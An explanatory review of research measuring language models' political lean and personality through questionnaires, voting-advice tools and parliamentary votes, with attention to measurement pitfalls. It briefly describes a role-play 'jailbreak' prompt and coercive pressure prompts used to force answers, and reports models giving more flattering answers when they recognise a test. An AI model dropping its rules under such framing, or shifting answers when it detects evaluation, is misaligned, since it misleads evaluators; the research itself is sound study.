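D and R are the numbers of pro-Democratic and pro-Republican answers, and N is the total number of answers. H is the entropy of the shares of pro-Democratic, pro-Republican and neutral answers, −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when all the answers fall in one class and log₂3 when they are evenly spread. A score of +1 means the model always took the Democratic side. Inconsistency lowers the score sharply. A model that gave eight pro-Democratic answers, one pro-Republican and one neutral would have a direction of 0.70 but a final score of 0.29.

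Peng and colleagues scored the 41 models that gave enough valid answers. They classed 10 as left-leaning (above 0.4), 19 as centre-left (0 to 0.4), 12 as centre-right (−0.4 to 0) and none as further right. The average score was 0.23. Claude 3 Sonnet and the Chinese model InternLM2.5 20B scored a full 1.00, while Google's Gemma 2 27B had the lowest score, −0.39.

Twelve of the 41 models were classed as centre-right, which is partly a real departure from the compass results. Gemma 2's score was clearly on the Republican side. But the "centre-right" class begins immediately below zero, so it can also include models that had almost no lean or gave contradictory answers from run to run. Centre-right was also the most common class among American models, with seven, against six centre-left and three left-leaning. The differences between regions were not statistically significant.

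Kurtulus and Kruspe, whose study appears below, summarise what seems to be an earlier version of this comparison. They report that 76% of the models preferred the Democratic candidate in the 2024 presidential election, and that the lean was less distinct on less polarised topics. The models' views on those topics did not always match their partisan scores. For example, some centre-right models were in the group most concerned about discrimination, and concern about climate change was moderate or high in most models but had the lowest possible score in some.

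Many models refused to answer. The average response rate was 66%, and only 45% for models without public weights. When the ordinary prompt failed, the researchers used a "jailbreak", which told the model to play a character free of its normal rules. Most models gave similar answers under both prompts. Still, a score based only on the questions a model answered without the jailbreak could differ from one based on all of them.

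### Votes on parliamentary motions

Questionnaire statements are short, few, and chosen by whoever designed the test. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) instead used 15,765 motions and initiatives from three parliaments: 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They kept only the part that proposes an action, because preambles often argue for the motion. Each model then voted for or against, and could also abstain on the Spanish initiatives. Most of the models were small and open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The others included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, so the results concern older or smaller models than those in the 2026 audit.

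The simplest way to match a model to parties is to count how often they vote alike. In the Netherlands, the models agreed most with left-wing parties such as the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals and GreenLeft–Labour, and least with the far-right PVV and Forum for Democracy. In Norway, they agreed most with the Red Party, the Socialist Left and the Greens, and least with the Conservatives and the Progress Party. In Spain, they agreed most with the left and very little with the conservative People's Party and the far-right Vox.

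Chen and colleagues also placed the models on a map of party positions. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists rate European parties on two scales, one for economics and one for culture, which runs from green and libertarian to traditional and nationalist. The researchers fitted a regression to predict these ratings from the parties' votes. When they left out one party at a time, votes alone accounted for 81–97% of the variation in the ratings. They then fed the models' votes into the same regression, which gave each model a position among the parties.

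On this map the models looked more moderate. In Norway they were close to Labour and the parties to its left, and in Spain they were between the moderate left and the centre, nearest to the Socialists and two Catalan parties. In the Netherlands they scored about 4 to 6 on economics, around the middle of a scale from 0 to 10. Their cultural scores were 5 to 6, close to the Christian Democrats, whereas GreenLeft–Labour and the other progressive parties scored 1 to 2. These positions are hard to reconcile with the models' high agreement with the Dutch left, and calling the Dutch result "left-progressive" gives more weight to the agreement scores than to the map.

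Erratic votes could make the two methods give different results by pulling a model towards the middle of the map, much as random answers do on the Political Compass Test. A habit of voting "for" could also do this, because the model would agree most often with the parties that supported the most motions, whatever those motions proposed.

A second experiment avoids the problem of voting habits. The researchers told the model that a particular party had proposed the motion, and repeated the vote with every party's name in turn. For each party, they calculated how much the share of "for" votes changed compared with naming no party. The motion's text stayed the same, so any change came from the name.

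Models usually supported a motion less when a right-wing party was named as its proposer. GPT-4o mini did so in all three countries, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so especially for the PVV and Vox. Naming a left-wing party had weaker and less consistent effects. But Llama 2 7B tended to support motions more when almost any Spanish party was named, and Mistral 7B supported them less when nearly any Norwegian party was named. A person might also vote differently on learning who proposed a motion, because the party's name helps them infer what the proposer hopes to achieve. Still, the results show that at least some of these models respond to party labels as well as to policies.

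### Candidate tests in Denmark

An advantage of voting-advice tools is that parties or candidates answer the same questions as the model. According to University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues used Danish tools of this kind in February and March 2026 to test models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. They asked the models to take positions on statements from candidate tests for the 2022 and 2026 elections, and placed the answers on an economic axis and a libertarian–authoritarian one. All the models were at or left of the centre, close to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

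Brandl and colleagues also asked chatbots to recommend a party to invented voters, whose views they took from real candidates' answers. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the economically right-wing Liberal Alliance. This doesn't fit with the chatbots simply steering voters towards their own position, which should have helped the Social Democrats. Some models never gave the Conservatives, the Liberals (Venstre) or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

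So a model's own answers are a poor guide to the advice it gives, which may be partly because it doesn't know the parties' positions well. In Germany, Dormuth and colleagues tested Wahl.Chat, an election assistant built on GPT-4 that could consult the parties' programmes. Its account of a party's position differed from the party's own answer on 25% of statements, and was the opposite on about 5.5%. A general chatbot without those documents could easily be worse on Danish parties.

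### The German Wahl-O-Mat

Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes before major elections, has attracted the most studies. The 2025 version has 38 statements on subjects such as military aid to Ukraine, rent caps and a general speed limit. Parties and users answer "agree", "neutral" or "disagree". If these count as 0, 1 and 2, the basic agreement between answers a and b over N statements is:

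A = (1/N) Σ (1 − |a − b|/2)

Matching answers earn a full point, opposite answers earn nothing, and a neutral answer earns half a point against a party that takes a side. Users can also give extra weight to statements that matter to them. A model that answered "neutral" throughout would get about 50% with any party that took a side on nearly everything, so 50% agreement means no particular affinity.

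Dormuth and colleagues put the statements to three models five times each, and had them choose which statements to weight double. The average agreement, in per cent, was:

| Party | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 (smaller, Llama-based version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 80.7 | 77.5 | 70.2 |
| Greens | 79.6 | 84.8 | 73.6 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 75.3 | 86.3 | 68.1 |
| BSW (newly formed party) | 65.1 | 67.5 | 56.8 |
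| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 47.5 | 45.2 | 49.4 |
| FDP (economically liberal) | 40.6 | 43.5 | 51.9 |
| AfD (far right) | 26.9 | 25.4 | 32.2 |

Low agreement with the AfD is weak evidence that a model is left-wing, since a centrist would disagree with it too. The gap between the two large mainstream parties is more informative. GPT-4o agreed with the SPD 28 points more than with the CDU/CSU, and DeepSeek V3 41 points more. The order of the top parties is less certain. GPT-4o's agreement with The Left had a standard deviation of almost 12 points across the five runs, so The Left's narrow lead over the Greens is not meaningful. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) found a similar overall order, with GPT-4 agreeing with the Greens on 74% of its answers, the SPD on 70%, the CDU/CSU on 50% and the AfD on 37%.

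Kurtulus and Kruspe, in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, asked each question 100 times and counted only exact matches, so a neutral answer or a refusal did not count as agreement with a party that took a side. In German, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the Greens on 84% of statements, the SPD on 76%, the CDU/CSU on 45% and the AfD on 26%. DeepSeek's chat model was closest to the SPD, at 71%. Grok 3 mini, which they tested only in English, matched the Greens on 66% and the CDU/CSU on 37%, although xAI's leadership had said it wanted Grok to be less "woke".

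The stricter rule makes scores hard to compare between languages. In English, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the Greens on only 58% of statements, but it also matched the AfD less often, on 11%. When agreement with parties at both ends of the spectrum rises or falls together, the cause is more likely a change in the number of neutral answers than a shift to the left or right.

Exler and colleagues turned party agreement into a single left–right score. They allocated seats in an imaginary Bundestag according to a model's agreement with each of the five parties, gave the parties values from −1 for The Left to +1 for the AfD, and averaged these values over the seats. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were on average 9% left of centre, those with 32 billion were 14% left, and the largest were 22% left. But the values follow the seating order in the chamber, which puts the Greens in the middle. Agreement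 with the Greens therefore pulls a model's score towards zero, so the scores probably understate how far left the models are.

The effect of size is also open to interpretation. There were only a few models of each size, and Peng and colleagues found no significant effect among the open models in their larger sample. Where the effect appears, small models may be answering less consistently. Debevc and colleagues found that the smallest model they tested, with a billion parameters, scored near the centre of the compass because its answers were almost unrelated to the statements.

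### Where the methods agree

These instruments have different weaknesses, which makes their agreement on direction more convincing. The Political Compass Test uses old statements and a debatable centre, but neither problem affects the Wahl-O-Mat, which compares a model's answers with those of German parties. The Wahl-O-Mat covers only 38 statements about one country's politics, while the parliamentary study used thousands of motions from three countries. In the 2026 audit, almost every model leaned left on economic questions, and this lean appeared on all three questionnaires.

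Measurements agree much less about how far models are from the centre than about which way they lean. The same general tendency can appear as −5 on the political compass, a position near the Danish Social Democrats, or a place in the middle of the Dutch parliament. The results vary partly because the models differ and partly because each scale puts its centre in a different place.

All of the methods also share the weakness of making the model choose. DeepSeek V3 replied to Dormuth and colleagues that as an AI it could not give personal opinions, and it took sides only after they told it to assume the role of a voter. A model can therefore get a strongly left-wing score even if it declines to take sides in ordinary use.

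The exceptions depend on the model version and the test. Gemma 2 27B had the most Republican score in the American comparison, but its successor, Gemma 3 27B, scored −3.87 on economics in the 2026 audit. Grok is even harder to place. Grok 3 mini was closest to the German Greens, Grok 4 was near the economic centre of the compass, and Grok 4.1 Fast was three points to the right of centre. All the Grok models in the audit gave socially progressive answers. Anyone describing Grok as right-wing or left-wing therefore needs to specify the version and the questions.

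## Giving a model a personality or temperament test

Unlike a political questionnaire, which collects opinions, a personality inventory has respondents describe themselves. They read statements such as "I am the life of the party" and rate how accurate each one is, usually from 1 to 5. Two Big Five inventories are especially common in work on chat models: the IPIP-NEO, with 300 statements, and the Big Five Inventory (BFI), with 44.

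### How a model takes an inventory

The prompt normally contains an instruction, one statement and the answer scale, and the model has to reply with a number. Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) used about the simplest version of this method in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*. They gave the BFI to three OpenAI models 20 times each, repeated any question that didn't get a valid number, and averaged the scores.

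Other researchers start a new conversation for every statement. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, also presented each item separately, but they recorded the option to which the model gave the highest probability instead of having it write an answer. This method produces the same answer to the same prompt every time, which leaves no variation for the usual statistics, so they added one of 50 short biographies to each prompt ("I like to remodel homes") and used five wordings of the instruction and five of the answer scale. Each of the 1,250 combinations served as one respondent. With 419 items from two inventories and 11 related tests, every model gave 523,750 answers.

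The researcher first reverses the scores on reverse-keyed items, those where agreement indicates less of the trait. On a five-point scale, the reversed score is 6 minus the answer. A model that answers 4 to "I am talkative" and 2 to "I am quiet" therefore scores 4 on both. Its extraversion score is the average over all the extraversion items.

In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), eight models refused nearly half the questions on standard self-assessment tests. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), newer models that had to reply in a fixed data format each refused less than 0.1% of the time. Either the models or the format could explain the difference.

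### The usual profile

Sakai and colleagues' average scores are typical. The last column gives the averages for a large human sample.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 3.04 |

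All three models score as more open, conscientious and agreeable than the average person, and less neurotic. GPT-5's conscientiousness score is about 1.6 human standard deviations above the human average. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) likewise reports that modern models score consistently high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism.

Sakai and colleagues argue that these scores reliably characterise each model, because the standard deviations over 20 runs were only 0.11 to 0.39, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 for people. But the human figures measure variation between people, while the models' figures measure variation between repeated runs of the same model. A person who filled in the BFI 20 times would probably get similar scores each time too.

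Part of this profile appeared before chat models did. In *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024) tested older language models related to Google's BERT, which could judge whether one sentence follows from another but were not built for conversation. They measured how strongly each statement implied each possible answer. The six English models all scored high on agreeableness and extraversion and low on neuroticism, but differed more in openness. A pleasant profile therefore can't come only from training a model to be a pleasant assistant, though that training may well strengthen it.

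Studies have also found differences between models. The review *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* calls reproducible, model-specific response patterns the most robust finding in the literature. One study it covers gave ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus a test that sorts people into 16 personality types, and the two models consistently got different types. Stability over longer periods is less certain. *Personality testing of large language models* found limited stability over time, but the earlier work on GPT-3.5 Turbo found steady scores for about four months.

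Serapio-García and colleagues make the strongest case that the scores mean something. They gave 18 models, some trained to follow instructions and some not, two inventories that measure the same five traits. In the versions of Llama 2 without this training, a trait's score on one inventory had almost no correlation with its score on the other. The correlation was about .8 in the largest Llama 2 chat model and .90 in GPT-4o. In GPT-4o and the larger instruction-trained versions of Google's PaLM, each trait also correlated more strongly with its counterpart on the second inventory than with the other four traits, but this was not true of several smaller models.

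These correlations are unlikely to be noise, but they come from comparing one model's answers under different biographies. If GPT-4o sounds more extraverted as one character than as another, it does so on both inventories. This is good evidence that it can play a character consistently, but little evidence of how extraverted it is without a biography.

### Scales between personality and politics

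Some scales measure motives closer to politics than the Big Five are. The best known is right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), which has three parts: submission to authority, aggression against people the authorities condemn, and attachment to convention. Despite the name, it doesn't measure support for right-wing parties.

The broadest study of this kind is by Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, who gave 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States 15 questionnaires on authoritarianism and related attitudes. The models first chose from a fixed scale, then answered the same statements freely. Three other language models judged the free answers, which counted as authoritarian only if all three agreed. The researchers corrected the resulting share for the judges' known errors:

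p = (observed share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the judges flag 20% of answers, and earlier checks show that they catch half of all authoritarian answers and wrongly flag 2% of the others. The corrected share is (0.20 − 0.02)/(0.50 − 0.02), or about 38%. Judges this strict miss many authoritarian answers, so the correction is large and the estimate is uncertain.

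On the free answers, the corrected share was 17% for DeepSeek V3.2, 21% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5 Mini, 31% for Gemini 3 Flash and 52% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Russian models had both the lowest share, 15% for YandexGPT, and the highest, 79% for GigaChat, so country of origin was a poor predictor of a model's share. The confidence intervals are very wide, with Grok's running from 34% to 100%.

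Einwiller and colleagues call the models' agreement with authoritarianism substantial, because someone who rejected authoritarianism entirely would score zero. Most people would not meet that demanding standard. The fixed-scale rates may also reflect a tendency to agree with any statement. On a questionnaire with equal numbers of authoritarian and anti-authoritarian statements, a model that agreed with everything would give an "authoritarian" answer half the time. The rates were much lower when the models wrote about politics in response to realistic requests.

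Grok's result is also hard to reconcile with the political tests, where Grok 4.1 Fast scored in the libertarian half of the compass. The two tests cover different things, and a "libertarian" score on the compass mostly reflects progressive answers on culture. Still, someone who saw only one of these scores would probably have guessed the other wrong.

Einwiller and colleagues also describe two narrower studies. Piedrahita and colleagues used the F-scale, an older and much criticised measure of authoritarianism, and questions about world leaders. They found that models generally favoured democratic values. Ozegalska-Lukasik and Lukasik gave models the right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) scale, the social dominance orientation scale and questions from international surveys. Einwiller and colleagues object that neither study tested models in realistic use.

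There are also scales for left-wing authoritarianism. In people, this trait correlates with support for censorship and revolutionary violence, although psychologists disagree about the concept. In *The Ethics Engine*, Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos (2025) built software that tests models on authoritarianism scales under different political personas. They consider the range of a model's scores across personas more informative than any single score.

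The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures how much weight someone gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Pellert and colleagues found that the older models they tested put more emphasis on the last three than politically moderate Americans do, a pattern associated with conservative views in people. This does not necessarily contradict the left lean of chat models, because the models tested were of a different kind and the pattern could also arise without any moral outlook. People on the left tend to rate care and fairness well above the other three foundations, while conservatives rate all five more evenly. A model that barely distinguished between the statements would also rate all five similarly and look conservative.

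Schwartz's theory of basic values covers ten aims that people find important to different degrees, such as security, conformity, achievement and hedonism. In its questionnaires, respondents read descriptions of people and rate how similar they are to each one. The models that Pellert and colleagues tested gave low ratings to most of the values, and one model hardly distinguished between the values. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, by Song, Choi and colleagues, gave eight newer open models a longer and a shorter version of the questionnaire. The two versions produced similar rankings of the ten values, with an average correlation of .74, but the correlation ranged from .42 for the smaller of OpenAI's two open models to .94 for the larger Gemma 3.

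### Whether traits and ideology go together in models

Researchers could test directly whether the human links between personality and ideology hold for models by giving many models both kinds of test and correlating the scores, but none of these studies did so. The closest evidence comes from Serapio-García and colleagues, who correlated conscientiousness with three Schwartz values that accompany it in people. For the largest PaLM model, the correlations were .74 for achievement, .73 for conformity and .59 for security. Conformity and security tend to go with conservative views in people, so the model reproduced part of the human pattern. However, these are again correlations across characters played by one model. They show that the model has learned which traits and values people tend to combine, but not whether more conscientious models are more conservative.

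The human correlation between openness and conservatism is so weak that a direct test would need about 370 independent models for an 80% chance of a significant result, if the correlation in models were the same size. Contreras, who tested 25 models, estimates that detecting even a correlation of .40 would take about 50. Models also vary too little for a correlation to show up reliably, because nearly all of them score high on openness and left of centre.

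Models score high on openness and lean left, but this does not confirm that their temperament and politics are linked, because they also score high on conscientiousness, which in people is weakly associated with leaning right.

### Flattering answers

People who fill in personality inventories often make themselves look better, a tendency that psychologists call social desirability bias. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, found the same pattern in models by changing only how many questions they asked at once. They divided a 100-item Big Five inventory into batches and started a new conversation for each batch. GPT-4's average scores changed as follows:

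| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

When the models were asked more questions at a time, their scores all moved in the direction people consider desirable. GPT-4 scored fairly close to the midpoint on all five traits when asked one question at a time, and had roughly the usual profile when asked twenty. All the other models Salecha and colleagues tested shifted too. Going from one question to ten moved Llama 3's scores by an average of 0.98 human standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62 and GPT-3.5's by 0.48, but Llama 2's by only 0.18. Larger and more recent models tended to shift more.

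Salecha and colleagues favour the explanation that the models recognise the test. Given five randomly chosen questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time. Recognition can produce the effect even when a model isn't keeping its answers consistent across a batch, which is another possible explanation. When the researchers asked GPT-4 a single question and told it that this was a Big Five survey, its score shifted about as much as it did with five questions.

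Paraphrasing the statements, shuffling them and changing the sampling temperature made little difference. Rewriting all the statements to be reverse-keyed, so that agreeing lowers the score, cut GPT-4's average shift from 0.81 to 0.38 points. A tendency to agree may therefore explain some of the shift but not all of it.

Song and colleagues' later experiment also suggests that models answer differently when they can recognize what an item measures. When the researchers rewrote questionnaire items to make the underlying trait or value less obvious, the models answered items about the same trait or value less consistently.

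### Agreeing with opposite statements

Flattery should at least produce a coherent picture, with a model that claims to be organised denying that it is messy. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agree with both. The researchers compared three models with about a million people who had taken a 50-item inventory online. If F is the average answer to the ordinary items and R the average for the reverse-keyed ones, their measure of "agree bias" is:

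A = F − (6 − R) = F + R − 6

A consistent respondent scores about zero, which was also the human average. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, which was very unusual by human standards. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people but within the normal human range. The measure is twice the response bias that Meyer and colleagues calculate, so a score of 1.5 means each answer was about three quarters of a point too high.

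Sühr and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback might make models tend to agree with test items, because raters may prefer models that agree with them. The larger study by Meyer and colleagues makes this less likely as a general explanation, because some of its 56 models tended to agree with everything while others tended to disagree. Five models, mostly small, gave the same number for all 300 items on the inventory. The commercial models were less biased than the open ones but, on average, more biased than people.

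Meyer and colleagues also tested whether respondents differ mainly in the trait or in response bias by comparing their averages on the ordinary and reverse-keyed items. Respondents with high averages on the ordinary items will have low averages on the reverse-keyed ones if the differences are mainly in the trait, but high averages on both if they are mainly in bias. For neuroticism, the correlation between the two averages, ρ, was −.82 in people and +.68 in models. Under the researchers' statistical model, response bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation, so they concluded that it explains most of the variation between models.

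This is consistent with Salecha and colleagues' results. Models may share a profile because flattery moves all their scores in the same direction, and one may still score higher than another because response bias varies between models. A reproducible difference between two models could then just mean that one of them reliably picks higher numbers.

### How a high alpha can hide contradictions

Researchers often defend a personality score by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the items on a scale vary together. For k items:

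α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Researchers reverse the scores on reverse-keyed items, then calculate the variances across respondents. Alpha is about 0 if the items are uncorrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly and by equal amounts. Researchers usually consider 0.7 adequate.

A model might answer 4 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The researcher reverses the second answer to a 2, and the average is 3. The model then appears moderately extraverted, and the score doesn't show that its two answers contradict each other.

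Now suppose that the pair belongs to a ten-item extraversion scale on which "I am quiet" is the only reverse-keyed item. Four models take the test without any regard to content. One answers 2 to everything, and the others answer 3, 4 and 5 to everything. Each item has a variance of 1.25 across the four models, so the item variances add up to 12.5. The total scores are 22, 30, 38 and 46, with a variance of 80. Alpha is therefore:

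α = 10/9 × (1 − 12.5/80) = 0.94

None of the answers had anything to do with extraversion, yet by the usual standard this is an excellent scale, and it seems to show that the fourth model is much more extraverted than the first. With four reverse-keyed items, the same four models would produce an alpha of −1.67, and with five they would all have the same total, so alpha could not be calculated.

Real models are less extreme, but Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern across 29 scales and tasks. When all or nearly all the items pointed the same way, the models' alphas ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the alphas fell to around zero or below, reaching −0.52 on one behavioural task. The share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −0.41 in people. A high alpha for a model therefore means little until we know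 how many of the items were reverse-keyed.

### Five traits that do not separate

Alpha is calculated for one scale at a time. Under the Big Five model, the items in the whole inventory should also form five groups. Psychologists test this with factor analysis, which identifies sets of items whose answers vary together. Sühr and colleagues ran this test on three models with the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the BFI, using 100 short biographies to create varied respondents. None of the models produced the five clean groups that human answers form. GPT-4 came closest, with some separation between ordinary and reverse-keyed items.

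They then measured how well the five-factor model fitted the answers. On one common index, where values of at least .95 are acceptable, GPT-4 reached .58 at best, GPT-3.5 .36 and Llama 2 .32. People reached only .71, on a different Big Five inventory, so this index alone is not a fair test of the models. When the analysis also allowed for narrower traits within each of the five and for a general tendency to agree, the fit for people came close to acceptable, but the software could not find a solution for the models. Even so, GPT-4's average alpha was at least .90, compared with .87 for people.

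Serapio-García and colleagues got better results, but these are inconclusive because the team mostly compared whole trait scores, which can give good results even when individual items do not. They also used different models and a much longer inventory, and longer inventories tend to be more reliable. Sühr and colleagues tested three models from 2023, so a newer model might do better.

Contreras instead started with statements about things that chat models do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and looked for the traits that emerged. Each of 25 models answered 300 items 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The direct statements formed five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The same groups appeared in both halves of the data, and mostly remained when Contreras excluded any one developer's models. None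 had a statistically reliable correlation with a Big Five trait, although 25 models are too few to rule out moderate correlations.

This suggests that models' self-descriptions have some structure of their own that human inventories may miss. The self-descriptions may still be inaccurate. Contreras found that most barely matched human ratings of the models' replies, and *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between self-reports and decisions. The self-descriptions also depended on the type of question. Contreras wrote some items as short scenarios with four possible responses, and models that scored high on a tendency in the direct statements were no more likely than others to score high on it in the scenarios.

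## Checking whether a score survives a change of wording

A tester who rewords a question slightly should get roughly the same political score. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, argued that testers had rarely checked this, and that the scores often changed when someone did. They reviewed the 12 studies that had by then given a language model the Political Compass Test. In ten of these, the prompt pushed the model to pick one of the test's four answers. Only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompt, and eight did not report settings such as temperature.

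### Forced answers and free ones

Röttger and colleagues first listed the four answers without telling the model that it had to choose one. They tested ten models, including versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, at temperature 0. Three of the four GPT versions never chose an answer, and the fourth chose one for only one of the 62 statements. The model that chose most often, a version of Mistral 7B, did so for only 75.8% of the statements. The researchers then read 100 of the replies that made no valid choice. The model emphasised that it could not express an opinion in 95 of them, gave arguments for both sides in 63, and refused to answer in only 6.

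The researchers then increased the pressure in steps, from "Only answer with the label" to a claim that the tester would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't choose. GPT-3.5 now chose an answer at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 almost never did. Llama 2 followed the plain instructions but stopped choosing when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. All 12 earlier studies had tested some version of GPT-3.5, so many early scores for ChatGPT came from choices it would not have made without pressure. Forced choices are still somewhat informative, because users sometimes demand a straight answer too, but they are weak evidence of what the model does when users don't demand one.

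Small changes to the question also moved the scores. Mistral 7B scored (−3.6, −5.2) when asked for its "perspective" on the statements and (−6.0, −3.5) when asked how it "perceives" them. GPT-3.5 scored (−1.5, −1.9) when asked how it perceives them and (−3.2, −4.4) when told to state its opinion. The scores in each pair are about three points apart, farther than the test's website placed Joe Biden from Donald Trump in 2020. "Perceives" produced the more left-wing of Mistral's two scores but the less left-wing of GPT-3.5's, so a tester could not correct for the word by subtracting a fixed amount. Across ten such wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral to 14.

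In a final experiment, the same two models were prompted to take a clear stance in formats such as a blog post or a podcast. GPT-4 classified the stances, matching human readers at least 99% of the time in a sample. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed in free text with 19 statements it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice version, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement. About two thirds of the changes on economic statements were from left to right.

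This does not necessarily mean the models were more right-wing when they wrote freely. A left-leaning model agrees mainly with left-wing statements, so if a writing task makes it disagree more often, most of its reversals will be to the right. The models may have agreed too readily with the listed statements or disagreed too readily in prose, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models in ways that resemble how people use them, and limiting claims to the setting tested. Both models, now long out of date, stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under all ten wordings, so the results don't show that the lean was imaginary. The models gave the same answer to some statements however the researchers asked, but their answers to others seemed to come from a range of opinions.

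### The order and form of the options

Even when the wording stays the same, the layout of the answers can affect which one a model picks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models. They shuffled the answers and measured how much more often than chance a model chose whichever one had the label "A". For a question with k options:

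A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

All the models were substantially biased toward answer A, especially the small ones. Swapping the order of the two answers to the question about sex could change GPT-2's answers from mostly male to mostly female, or vice versa.

When the researchers averaged over the different answer orders, models with only pretraining gave every answer almost equal probability on every question. Models with further training varied more, but most of their answers were still closer to an even spread than to the census. Even GPT-4, the most similar to real Americans, was closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions. A language model has no sex or health insurance, so an even spread is a reasonable response to questions about them, and such questions are a poor test of opinions.

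Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern in opinion surveys, and it undermines some claims about whom a model represents. A model that spreads its answers evenly will most resemble the group whose answers are most evenly spread. Earlier research had found that pretrained models best matched political moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, and these were the groups whose answers in those surveys were closest to an even spread. The models could therefore have looked moderate without holding moderate positions.

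Researchers disagree about which option models favour. *QSTN* (2025) describes earlier tests in which all nine models favoured the last option. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it came last instead of first. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the scale moved average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.8 points on a five-point scale, again towards later options. *GYROval* (2026) concludes that the bias differs from model to model, and that neither telling the model that the options are in random order nor asking it to reason step by step removes it. A tester who can see only a model's text replies therefore has to vary the order and average the results.

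Order effects seem smaller in recent models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which did not use a political questionnaire, 82.7% of model-question pairs produced the same answer in all 33 runs, even though 12 of the runs reversed the options. GPT-5 mini was an exception, with order effects of up to 23 percentage points. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) adds a control by asking the same question twice in the same order. Two of three closed models changed their answers to knowledge questions about as often on a plain repeat as after a reordering. Without that comparison, a tester could mistake ordinary randomness for an order effect.

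The reply format also affects the score. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They reversed the answer scale or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often had an effect larger than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. So a change of format could shift a model's apparent culture by more than people in different countries typically differ.

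In a second experiment, models judged pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on preferences between long-term and short-term thinking (0.77 on the researchers' measure) and almost none on preferences about hierarchy (0.015). Testing only hierarchy would have suggested that asking for reasons makes no difference.

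Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on the country. The original study had forced the model to choose between two outcomes. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "No preference" for every pair of countries when the scale had a neutral midpoint. This does not prove that GPT-4o is neutral, because a model can choose a midpoint just because it is available. In *QSTN*, 67% of models chose the middle category significantly more often on a five-point scale, and 89% did so on an eleven-point scale.

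### Three hundred versions of one test

One response to these problems is to vary the wording and layout deliberately, then report both the average score and its spread. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, by Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, does this for the Political Compass Test. The researchers tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Alibaba's Qwen 3, all open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They varied eight features of the prompt:

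- the language (14 options)
- any introductory text
- the wording of the instruction
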